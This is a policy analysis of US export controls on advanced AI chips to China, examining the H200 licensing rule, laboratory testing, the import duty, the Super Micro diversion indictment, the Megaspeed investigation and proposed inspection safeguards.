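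BIS receives the exporter's own count but would need delivery records to check it. Public accounts are little help. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) breaks down revenue by where its direct customers are headquartered and warns that the chips may go somewhere else.

The supply certificate is much harder to make honestly. The exporter must show that sales to China will not cause "any delay" to US customers' orders for any of its advanced chips, and that they will not take up factory capacity needed for those orders. But the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips share the same production process and packaging lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. CNAS points out that TSMC's chief executive had described that capacity as "about three times short" of demand, and that a leading supplier of the chips' memory had sold out for 2026. Nvidia reported "certain supply constraints"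 on its newer systems in the July filing.

McGuire concludes that BIS would probably have to block most or all exports if it applied the conditions faithfully. But an exporter has two ways round the supply condition. The rule allows for "normal lead times", so a six-month wait is not a delay for a customer who always waits that long, and chips already in stock use no new factory capacity. An American customer whose order is late might still complain, but it would have to link the delay to a Chinese order. IAPS, another think tank, adds in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) that the factories have no reason to report how they divide their capacity.

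The supply condition borrows from the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. According to Bloomberg's Eastland, Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House support, to keep the bill out of the annual defence legislation. Congress dropped the proposal, and within weeks BIS was asking exporters to certify that they were giving American buyers priority.

For the remaining items, the exporter mostly passes on what the buyer has told it. The buyer describes its guards and screening procedures and lists the customers who will use the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out computing must also promise not to give the weights (the learned parameters) of AI models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. BIS would struggle to detect a transfer of weights over a network inside China. It ordinarily checks through site visits,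 which it seldom makes in China.

CNAS doubts that a company such as Alibaba would turn away a customer that the Communist Party wanted it to serve, because Chinese law requires companies to help the security services. IAPS adds that a buyer can acquire hundreds of thousands of chips in one purchase, and that threatening to cut off supply has little effect after that. BIS could reduce this problem by licensing smaller batches and checking each one before approving the next, but the rule does not require it to.

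An exporter that submits a false certificate can lose its licence or face penalties. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), a law firm's briefing, recent enforcement cases show that a buyer's signed assurance does not protect a seller who had other evidence that it was false. McGuire argues that Commerce could hardly ever prove that a certificate was knowingly false. That seems right for claims about factory capacity, where prosecutors would have to show what a company believed about a complicated market. It also seems right for claims about remote users, where the exporter can say that it repeated the buyer's list. It seems too pessimistic for sales figures, because invoices and shipping records would contradict a company that invented American deliveries.

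### What the laboratory tests

Every shipment must pass through an independent laboratory in the United States before export. The laboratory confirms that four figures are at or below those in the application: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, the speed of the chip's connections to other devices, and the amount of memory in its package. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the test as covering "performance and security", but the rule does not specify a security test.

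TPP is hard to measure because it is a theoretical maximum. Running calculations on a chip gives a laboratory only a lower bound. To confirm the maximum, the laboratory has to identify the circuit and work out how many of its processing units are active. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), a presidential proclamation on chip tariffs, sets technical bands that put the MI325X above 20,800, within 1% of the licence limit, and the H200 in a band that ends at 17,500. A small measurement error could therefore affect the MI325X's eligibility but not the H200's.

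A laboratory qualifies if it has its headquarters in the United States, no controlling owner from China or another country under a US arms embargo, no financial stake in any party to the sale, and the expertise to do the work. It must not gain anything from the export except its fee. The exporter finds a laboratory and sends its name and address to BIS, which does not accredit laboratories in advance. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and case-by-case review is then suspended for its clients until they find another. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises exporters to budget for the test, so the company that wants the chips to pass chooses and pays the tester. Trials with pollution auditors in India have measured how much this arrangement distorts results.

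The rule lets the laboratory test a representative sample from each batch and sets no sample size. Testing a single chip would expose a batch made up entirely of the wrong model, but a few wrong chips mixed into a batch are harder to catch. If 1% of the chips in a large batch were more powerful than declared, a sample of 59 would miss all of them 55% of the time. The rule also does not require the laboratory to seal the crates or record serial numbers, so the certificate does not prove that the tested chips are the ones exported.

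The laboratories' names do not appear to be public. The rule neither requires nor forbids back-checks, in which BIS or a second laboratory would retest some of the chips, and BIS does not seem to have published any results.

Even a flawless laboratory test can confirm only what the product is, because an H200 performs identically in a university and in a military laboratory. The product's identity was also the claim least in doubt, since the H200 is a mass-produced chip with a public data sheet and Nvidia has little to gain from passing off a better chip as an H200. The test would be more useful for checking a server builder or reseller with a less valuable reputation. The policy's critics worry most about the buyer's identity and conduct, and the rule has no comparable test for either.

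### The 25% levy

Trump had announced that the government would take 25% of the H200 revenue, but the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they would not otherwise need to pass through the United States on their way to China. The licensing rule requires them to be tested in the United States, so the exporter has to import them first. A proclamation that Trump signed the day before the rule took effect puts a 25% duty on that import.

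The duty applies to chips in two narrow technical bands, which fit the H200 and the MI325X. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, so in practice it falls on chips that will be re-exported. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the proclamation never mentions the export rule, although the two overlap. IAPS thinks a court might strike down the arrangement, but the companies best placed to sue are Nvidia and AMD, which benefit from it.

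The government earns the duty only if BIS approves the sale, so it has a financial reason to approve it, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and comes later. IAPS puts the maximum revenue at about $6.75 billion. That is only 0.13% of federal tax receipts, so it is a weak motive for the Treasury. It is also nearly 29 times BIS's budget for fiscal 2026, but BIS does not keep the money. The political motive is probably stronger, since the president had announced the deal himself and an official who refused a licence would be undoing it.

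Decisions on Nvidia's older H100 could help show whether the fee influences approvals. The H100 meets the rule's technical limits but falls outside the tariff bands, so the fee would not apply. CNAS assumes that the administration will license only chips subject to the fee. If BIS approved H200s for a buyer but refused the same buyer H100s, which have slower memory, security concerns could not easily explain the difference.

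The administration argues that controlled sales help American industry. Kessler said that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ITIF, a think tank that favours the sales, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the ban suited Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips even if they are worse. It adds that the United States keeps its lead because Nvidia has moved on to better chips. CNAS counters that the cap would let China buy more than twice the computing power its own factories were likely to produce in 2026.

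### Licences, shipments and a stockpile in Hong Kong

China limited H200 sales more than BIS did. In January 2026 Chinese customs reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while officials told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. On 24 February David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

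Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The US Defense Department has identified Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". The rule uses a separate definition of a military end user, so that label does not by itself disqualify a buyer, but Tencent's approval suggests that BIS accepted assurances its critics would not.

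Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the company did not say how much of this came from the H200. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Her statement came a day after BIS issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

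Earlier that month, Reuters had cited two people as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. One person said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

These figures are hard to reconcile. The IAPS revenue estimate implies a price of about $30,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, roughly the number delivered to the internet companies, but the Hong Kong stock would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may not have booked those chips as sales yet, other firms may have shipped them, or the count may be wrong. Nvidia did not respond to Reuters. If the Hong Kong chips left the United States under licence, BIS should have a laboratory certificate for every shipment and customs should have collected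 about $4.5 billion.

Reuters's sources also said that small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries. Scarcity makes such sales very profitable. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $900,000 in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. That is about $112,500 per chip, including the server's other parts. An approved buyer could make tens of thousands of dollars per chip by reselling to someone BIS would have refused.

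The weakest part of the rule, the buyers' promises about screening and access, has therefore had little testing. Chips in a warehouse train no models and have no remote users, so those promises have applied to perhaps tens of thousands of chips for a few months. BIS does not appear to have disqualified a laboratory or penalised anyone for a false H200 certificate, but with so few chips in use, that is weak evidence of honesty. If the stockpile exists, it gives BIS a better chance than usual to check the exporters' paperwork, because inspectors could compare a few hundred serial numbers with the export records before the chips disperse.

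In December congressional leaders agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. According to Eastland, the act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200 is a generation older, so BIS could keep licensing it based on the same certificates. However, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

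## The Super Micro indictment: when inspectors are shown false equipment

Comparing serial numbers with export records helps only if the machines carrying the numbers are real. On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers that use Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accuse them of sending servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia and of trying to deceive the company's auditors and a Commerce Department inspector. One has pleaded guilty, another denies the charges and the third has not appeared in court. Most of this account therefore still rests on prosecutors' allegations, which have not been tested at trial.

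### The alleged route

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names three defendants. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development of the manufacturer. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

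Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified in the case only as Company-1, what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1, which shipped them on to Chinese buyers. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That sum covers everything it bought, though news reports often treat it as the value of the diverted goods. Prosecutors' figure for the servers that went to China is at least $510 million, and it covers only a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025.

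The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly supplied false records and messages showing Company-1 as the end user, to get the orders through Super Micro's internal approval. They also allegedly produced false leases that suggested Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

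The Justice Department's announcement cites licence requirements for China and Hong Kong but does not mention a licence application for the sales to Company-1. If those sales needed no licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no application to review. Super Micro's compliance staff may then have been the only people who examined the buyer's papers before the servers shipped.

### Who checked, and when

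As Company-1's orders grew, the compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly had the holds removed, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) describes an allegation that one auditor was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense, while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the warehouse.

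Super Micro carried out an audit in August 2025, and the Commerce Department did a post-shipment verification in December. Prosecutors allege that both times the conspirators set out replicas in place of servers that had already gone to China. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

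The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement what first alerted investigators. Export cases generally take years, but prosecutors filed this indictment about three months after the December inspection. The FBI and BIS were probably already investigating, so the officer may have had a good idea of what was in the warehouse. Prosecutors describe the display as an attempt to pass the inspection but do not say whether it succeeded, so the case is weak evidence that the government's visit failed. It is stronger evidence that the company's own audits failed, if Company-1 could keep buying after compliance staff had tried to stop its orders.

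Prosecutors describe evidence that did not come from counting servers, including encrypted messages about quantities and delivery addresses in China, and surveillance footage of Sun and another broker preparing the warehouse for the Commerce inspection.

### The replies and the state of the case

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The charges announced in March did not include obstruction. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The export-control count alone carries up to 20 years in prison.

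Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to start in November 2026, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that it was delayed until March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Sun's plea makes him a possible witness, but it does not prove the case against Liaw.

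Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in March that the men had deceived the company too and it had severed ties with them. Its independent directors opened an investigation with help from a law firm and a consultancy. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

The word "current" matters because Liaw was a senior leader until March. He helped found the company in 1993 and was a close confidant of Liang, according to Fortune (2026). If the allegations are true, the compliance staff who put holds on Company-1's orders were blocking sales that a founder and board member wanted.

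### What a prepared site can hide

A site visit is more useful than a review of the paperwork when it produces evidence that the buyer did not create. Counting boxes and reading labels does not produce such evidence. Labels are documents too, and the buyer has had them since delivery, so reading more of them adds almost nothing if someone has staged the site.

A few real tests are enough to detect wholesale diversion. The sampling rule calls for 59 chips because it is designed to find a gap of 5%. If a buyer has sent away 90% of its servers and replaced them with replicas, a server chosen at random has a 10% chance of being real, and the chance that three are all real is one in a thousand. An inspector would therefore learn more by having three randomly chosen servers switched on than by reading every label in the building.

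Ordinary questions about the business can also help. Company-1 was supposedly keeping its servers in storage, where they would earn nothing and lose value as newer chips came out. A company might have an innocent reason to do this, such as a data centre that is still waiting for power. But if an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, $2.5 billion buys roughly 5,000 to 8,000 of them. At about 10 kilowatts each, they would need 50 to 80 megawatts before cooling. A landlord or an electricity company could have told the auditors whether Company-1 had arranged for that much power. Avellar and Grunewald similarly point out that even without a list of serial numbers, an inspector can see that a building is too small for the chips it is supposed to hold.

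Both visits also came late. The $510 million worth of servers had been gone for about three months by August and about seven by December. By then, even a perfect inspection could only have led to prosecutions and stopped later orders. A hold on the next shipment can prevent a loss if the people who profit from the sale cannot lift it.

### Four ways of looking

Avellar and Grunewald compare physical visits with three cheaper alternatives and rate how effective each is.

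| Method | What it can confirm | Staff and access | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical visit | The chosen equipment is on site and, if inspectors test it, works | Inspectors who travel, entry to the building and its inventory records | High cost, and replicas if inspectors only read labels | High |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Equipment with the right labels is in front of the camera now | A remote auditor, and site staff to carry the camera | Staged rooms or synthetic video, and the auditor cannot touch anything | Medium |
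| Fixed video monitoring | Nobody has visibly moved the equipment in view | Access to install cameras, then people to review the footage | A false video feed, and no view of the chips inside the servers | Medium |
| Short-notice request to return a chip | The chosen chip exists and was close enough to arrive in time | A chip register, the owner's cooperation, and trained staff and secure storage at a US post | Replicas or swapped serial numbers | High |

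The "high" rating for physical visits depends on what the inspectors do there. Avellar and Grunewald reserve it for methods that even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would find hard to evade. They cite the Super Micro indictment as a warning and advise inspectors to check company representatives' identities against names submitted in advance, examine labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. A visit without those steps probably deserves the "low" rating they give document checks, because it relies on the same claims.

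A live video tour is a weaker version of the same thing, but it is cheap enough to repeat. Its value depends on who chooses what the camera shows. The auditor who allegedly received Sun's photographs and videos saw what Sun wanted to show. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the auditor give unpredictable instructions during the call, such as to hold up a code, walk to a particular rack or open a server, and that the camera cryptographically sign its footage with the time and place. This would make a false feed harder to produce, though not impossible, and staff could still open a server prepared in advance.

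Fixed cameras have a longer history in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal any tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to carry a digital certificate of its identity and to be within view of another camera. The IAEA's purpose-built cameras are not commercially available. Avellar and Grunewald found an ordinary security camera that seemed suitable, but they could not confirm that it records the time and location.

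The IAEA's early inspections in Iraq concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to find the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. A camera in a data centre would similarly miss servers that a buyer diverted before they got there. Warehouse footage in the Super Micro case became useful evidence, but it showed what people were doing before the inspection, when they presumably did not expect investigators to see it.

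Return requests avoid the problem of a room prepared for inspectors. BIS or an auditor would pick a serial number at random, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, which would examine it and send it back. The deadline makes it difficult to fetch a chip from another country first. The method would also work for servers in storage, unlike signals from the chip, which require a running machine connected to a network.

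Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would hardly disturb a data centre, because operators already replace faulty chips and the requests would add only a small fraction to this work. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. The added work depends on how many chips BIS wants to see. A site with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year, so recalling 59 would add two-thirds to that number. A site with 2,000 chips would replace about nine, so recalling 59 would add more than six times that number. Recalling three chips would be little trouble at either site and would catch a buyer that had sent nearly all its chips away, but it would usually miss the loss of a few percent of them.

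BIS does not currently use return requests for export controls. It would first need a central register of chips and their owners, and staff at diplomatic posts who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Short notice needs consent

The list of serial numbers should come from someone other than the buyer. Super Micro built the servers and could have supplied one, so the lack of a list was probably not the main problem in this case. Inspectors should draw their sample after they arrive, so that the operator cannot group the real machines together beforehand. They should then have the chosen servers switched on and, where possible, verify the chips' identities cryptographically. A site owner may object that this interrupts customers' work or exposes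 their data, so inspectors may have to wait for a machine to become free.

Short-notice inspections are harder to arrange because BIS officers have no general right to enter a building in another country. They need the host government to tolerate the visit and the owner to let them in. BIS's usual advance notice leaves time to prepare a site, as Sun and the other broker allegedly did before the December inspection, but an officer who arrives unannounced may be turned away, and a government that objects could refuse later visits. Return requests do not require entry to the building, but the owner still has to hand over the chip. A register that covered resales abroad would also need help from resellers and foreign governments, which Avellar and Grunewald doubt would be available everywhere.

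One solution is to obtain the buyer's consent to inspections before the sale. As a licence condition, BIS could require the buyer to admit inspectors within 48 hours and let them choose which machines to test. It could treat a refusal as a failed check and stop further shipments. The condition would not bind the host government, and the threat to stop shipments would matter much less once the buyer had all the chips it wanted. Where a sale needs no licence, the exporter would have to put the same terms in its contract. But at Super Micro, if the indictment is right, Liaw and Chang were two of the people with influence over the sales to Company-1.

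## Megaspeed: a supplier's contact with the investigators of its customer

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment, and US officials suspected it of sending some of the chips to China. In August 2025 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, wrote to the agents investigating Megaspeed and told them their superior had given him permission to write. The Justice Department later took over the case, and the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026. Nobody has established that Teter's message caused the Justice Department's takeover or the delay in listing Megaspeed.

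### Unopened boxes in Malaysia

Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed began in 2023 as a Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Megaspeed put Nvidia equipment into data centres in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers from there. NDTV Profit notes that selling computing power to Chinese customers is not inherently illegal. The investigators wanted to know whether the chips themselves had gone to China.

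A BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in September 2024 because the size of its purchases looked suspicious. Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا* summarises a New York Times investigation in which three people described the inspections. They said officials were worried to find Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, since someone could ship it elsewhere after the inspectors left. Officials also suspected that some chips had already reached China, but had no conclusive proof. They passed their concerns to Nvidia and the authorities in Singapore and Malaysia.

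Shilov puts Megaspeed's purchases at roughly $2 billion. A year later, The Daily Beast's *Embattled Trump Goon Vows Public Showdown in Wild Crashout* gave a reported figure of more than $4.8 billion. Both figures measure purchases, not smuggling, and the second may be higher only because Megaspeed kept buying. Nobody has published a comparison of the serial numbers of the chips sold with those of the chips on site. According to The Business Times' opinion column *Jensen Huang begins with ignorance and ends with arrogance* (2026), Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told House members that he did not know how many chips Megaspeed had bought.

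The Commerce and Justice departments gave their own dates in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) details. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

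Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia imposed the ban after some staff at a Megaspeed data centre did not want visiting Nvidia employees to examine the systems, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. The date of the ban is less certain than the joint statement suggests. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of Teter's testimony dates Nvidia's decision to block sales to October 2025, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

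### The call and the email

In the summer of 2025, Singapore police questioned Alice Huang and stopped her from leaving the country. Jensen Huang then spoke to Megaspeed's lawyer, which prompted Teter to contact the Commerce Department, according to Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*. Teter gave this account in a closed-door interview with House members.

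Teter called Kessler, who runs BIS, and asked whether BIS had been involved in the detention, according to people familiar with the call who spoke to Bloomberg. They said it had not. Hindustan Times carries the Bloomberg report as *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*.

IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy* relays a New York Times report of 9 November 2026 that described the email to the agents. Teter asked for a meeting and said that Kessler had allowed him to get in touch. When the agents declined, Teter questioned their refusal and cited Kessler's permission. This alarmed some of the investigators, who had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the inquiry. They forwarded the email to Kessler, who replied within hours that they should handle the case according to the regulations.

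Some officials still regarded the contact as a breach of procedure that could taint the case, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work and later took over the investigation.

Teter has since told the House committees that Kessler did give him permission to speak to the enforcement officials. A Commerce official says Kessler did not order the agents to share information or direct them to meet Nvidia. Both accounts can be true, because an official can allow a company to ask a question without telling his staff to answer it, though the staff who receive the question may find it hard to tell the difference.

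| Question | On the record | From unnamed officials | Not known publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Kessler approve the contact? | Teter testified that he did | Kessler did not order a meeting or the sharing of information | What Kessler told Teter |
| Did Nvidia learn anything about the case? | Agents told Teter that sharing information would be "highly unusual" | The agents refused to meet him | How Kessler answered on the telephone |
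| When did Justice take over? | After the June 2025 inspection | After the August email, following a request to pause | The exact date and the reasons |
| Did Megaspeed send chips to China? | Megaspeed denies it, and the joint statement announced no charges | Officials suspected it in 2024 but lacked proof | How many chips are missing, if any |

The transfer has at least two innocent explanations. BIS cannot prosecute, so it needs the Justice Department once a case turns criminal, and the joint statement describes the transfer as the next step after the inspection. Alternatively, prosecutors may have wanted to protect the case from suspicion that Nvidia had inside information. If so, the email caused the transfer, but it is hard to see how Nvidia gained from a criminal inquiry into its customer.

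Officials told the Times that the handover was unusual and may have delayed efforts to stop shipments. The Business Times columnist concludes from Senator Elizabeth Warren's questions that neither the FBI nor the Justice Department seems to have interviewed Jensen Huang or his team about chip smuggling. That could mean the criminal inquiry has been slow, or that prosecutors are working through documents first.

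Nvidia says it contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance. Commerce says it followed the regulations. Megaspeed says inspections by Nvidia and by the US and Malaysian authorities found no evidence of violations. It has also begun an internal investigation into suspected diversion and offered to cooperate with the US authorities, according to IBTimes UK.

Megaspeed's claim about the inspections may well be accurate, since the officials who went to Malaysia had suspicions but no proof. But the claim is only modest evidence that Megaspeed kept its chips, because boxes were left unopened and Jensen Huang testified that some employees resisted a closer look.

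CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee* reports that Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), which would give him a possible conflict of interest in Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and its investigators. An Nvidia spokesperson said Teter did not know of the affair when he called Kessler.

### Supplies after the "no sell" decision

Nvidia's ban did not bind anyone else. Teter told the House committees that he may not have informed Nvidia's customers in Southeast Asia about it, so some of them may have kept selling equipment with Nvidia chips to Megaspeed.

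Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, reportedly received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* attributes this to the New York Times and says the chips came through third parties or from Nvidia. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed. If that is right, the department was allowing shipments to a company its own agents suspected, and there should be a dated document showing the permission.

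An Entity List entry would have bound every seller of controlled goods, including resellers unaware of Nvidia's ban. BIS might still have had to name Speedmatrix separately, because in November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to some affiliates of listed companies. A listing also does not guarantee that supplies stop. Reuters reports that a Chinese university bought H200s in October 2026 while on a US export blacklist.

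Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection in Singapore. The criminal investigation was still open, so an open investigation evidently does not prevent BIS from listing a suspect. Prosecutors sometimes want to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive.

According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), Singapore's investigators held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing servers, and two people familiar with the case described limited cooperation from Washington.

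### How a supplier can put pressure on BIS

BIS needed Nvidia's help to investigate Megaspeed. Only Nvidia and its resellers had full records of what they had sold, and Nvidia's engineers knew far more about the equipment than the agents did. BIS therefore had to ask a possible subject of the inquiry for evidence. It was also unclear who ran Nvidia's compliance work. Jensen Huang told House members that Teter was in charge of it, but Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says Teter denied this.

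Commerce also relied on Nvidia for policy advice. In early 2026 it gave Nvidia the conditions it was proposing for H200 sales to China. Nvidia got edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps from Tencent and Baidu. At Kessler's request, Teter then joined a call with US agencies to explain what the Chinese companies wanted. Reuters could not establish whether Commerce adopted any of the companies' edits. Regulators often ask companies whether a condition is workable, but here the buyers commented privately on conditions meant to restrain them.

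Teter could also go to the agents' superior. Kessler writes the rules, can decide licences and oversees the investigators, so a large chip company has many legitimate reasons to call him. An agent who receives an email citing Kessler's permission has to consider whether refusing will annoy him. The agents refused anyway and Kessler told them to follow the rules, so Nvidia does not seem to have got what it asked for from the reported exchange. A subtler effect, such as agents avoiding cases involving powerful suppliers, would be very hard to detect from one episode. Researchers have, however, measured pressure from applicants in patent and medicine offices.

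Congress is also examining the finances of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his family. Before he took office, he ran Cantor Fitzgerald, an investment bank that then held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock, according to CBS News. His sons now run it. In her opening statement on 3 December, Warren said that Lutnick's family evidently holds Nvidia stock and that President Trump apparently owns tens of millions of dollars' worth (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

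A bank can hold shares for trading or for clients, so the $1.2 billion does not show how much Lutnick stood to gain. A data centre due to open in Malaysia in 2027 raises a more specific concern. The New York Times reports that its operator is a Cantor client and that it will supply computing to a Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Commerce's rules affect whether that business can go ahead. Lutnick says he has "nothing to hide", and none of these reports connects a financial interest to a decision about Megaspeed.

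### Political direction and the stalled Entity List

Commerce may have left Megaspeed off the list for reasons unrelated to Nvidia. Trump said on 16 November that Lutnick may have held off to avoid angering China, according to Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list "for months". He blamed Commerce, which he said "has the pen".

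Many other companies were in the same position. In her July 2026 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren cites reports that BIS had declined to list more than 100 foreign companies flagged as security risks. She writes that BIS had added no entries since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. The letter is inconsistent about who was responsible. Warren writes in one place that BIS refuses to add the companies, and in another that the administration blocks BIS from adding them.

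A president may decide that good relations with Beijing are worth some loss of enforcement. Unlike a supplier's lobbying for a customer, that decision affects companies regardless of who supplies them, and voters and Congress can hold him responsible for it if he is open about it. Better inspections would not help much, because BIS could prove diversion and still not be free to act.

The general freeze could explain why Commerce did not list Megaspeed between 9 October 2025 and the summer of 2026, but not why it didn't do so between the June inspection and 9 October. In those earlier months, BIS may have lacked evidence, or the Justice Department's request to pause may have stopped it. Teter also approached Kessler and the agents during that period, so internal records from those months are more useful to investigators than any written later.

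### Safeguards that might have helped

A log of company contacts is the easiest remedy. Kessler would have had to record Teter's call, including what he asked and what permission he received, and the agents would have added the email to the log. An inspector general could then have established within days what House members were still asking about more than a year later, although the log would not have stopped Teter from calling.

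A barrier between policy officials and investigators would have protected the agents more directly. Kessler could still discuss licences and regulations with Nvidia but would have to send any question about an open case to a designated lawyer. The barrier should work in only one direction, so that investigators can still tell licensing officers when a buyer is under investigation. Otherwise, the officers may approve more chips for it.

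Nvidia had a fair reason to want guidance, because the knowledge standard could make it liable for a customer's diversion. The designated lawyer could tell Nvidia in writing to stop or continue sales without revealing the evidence. A written instruction would also have settled the dispute over whether Commerce permitted the later shipments.

Written reasons for the transfer, combined with a deadline, would probably have made the biggest practical difference. The Justice Department would state when and why it was taking the case, and whether BIS could still restrict the company in the meantime. BIS would then have, say, 30 days to decide whether to list the company. If the reports about Speedmatrix are correct, a decision in autumn 2025 could have stopped several months of shipments. Prosecutors would need to keep some of the reasons secret, but an inspector general could read them.

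None of this would overcome an instruction from the White House. For that, the agencies would need a recorded vote on each proposed listing and a way to appeal if Commerce did not act, as they already have for disputed licences. The president could still refuse a listing, but his refusal would be on record.

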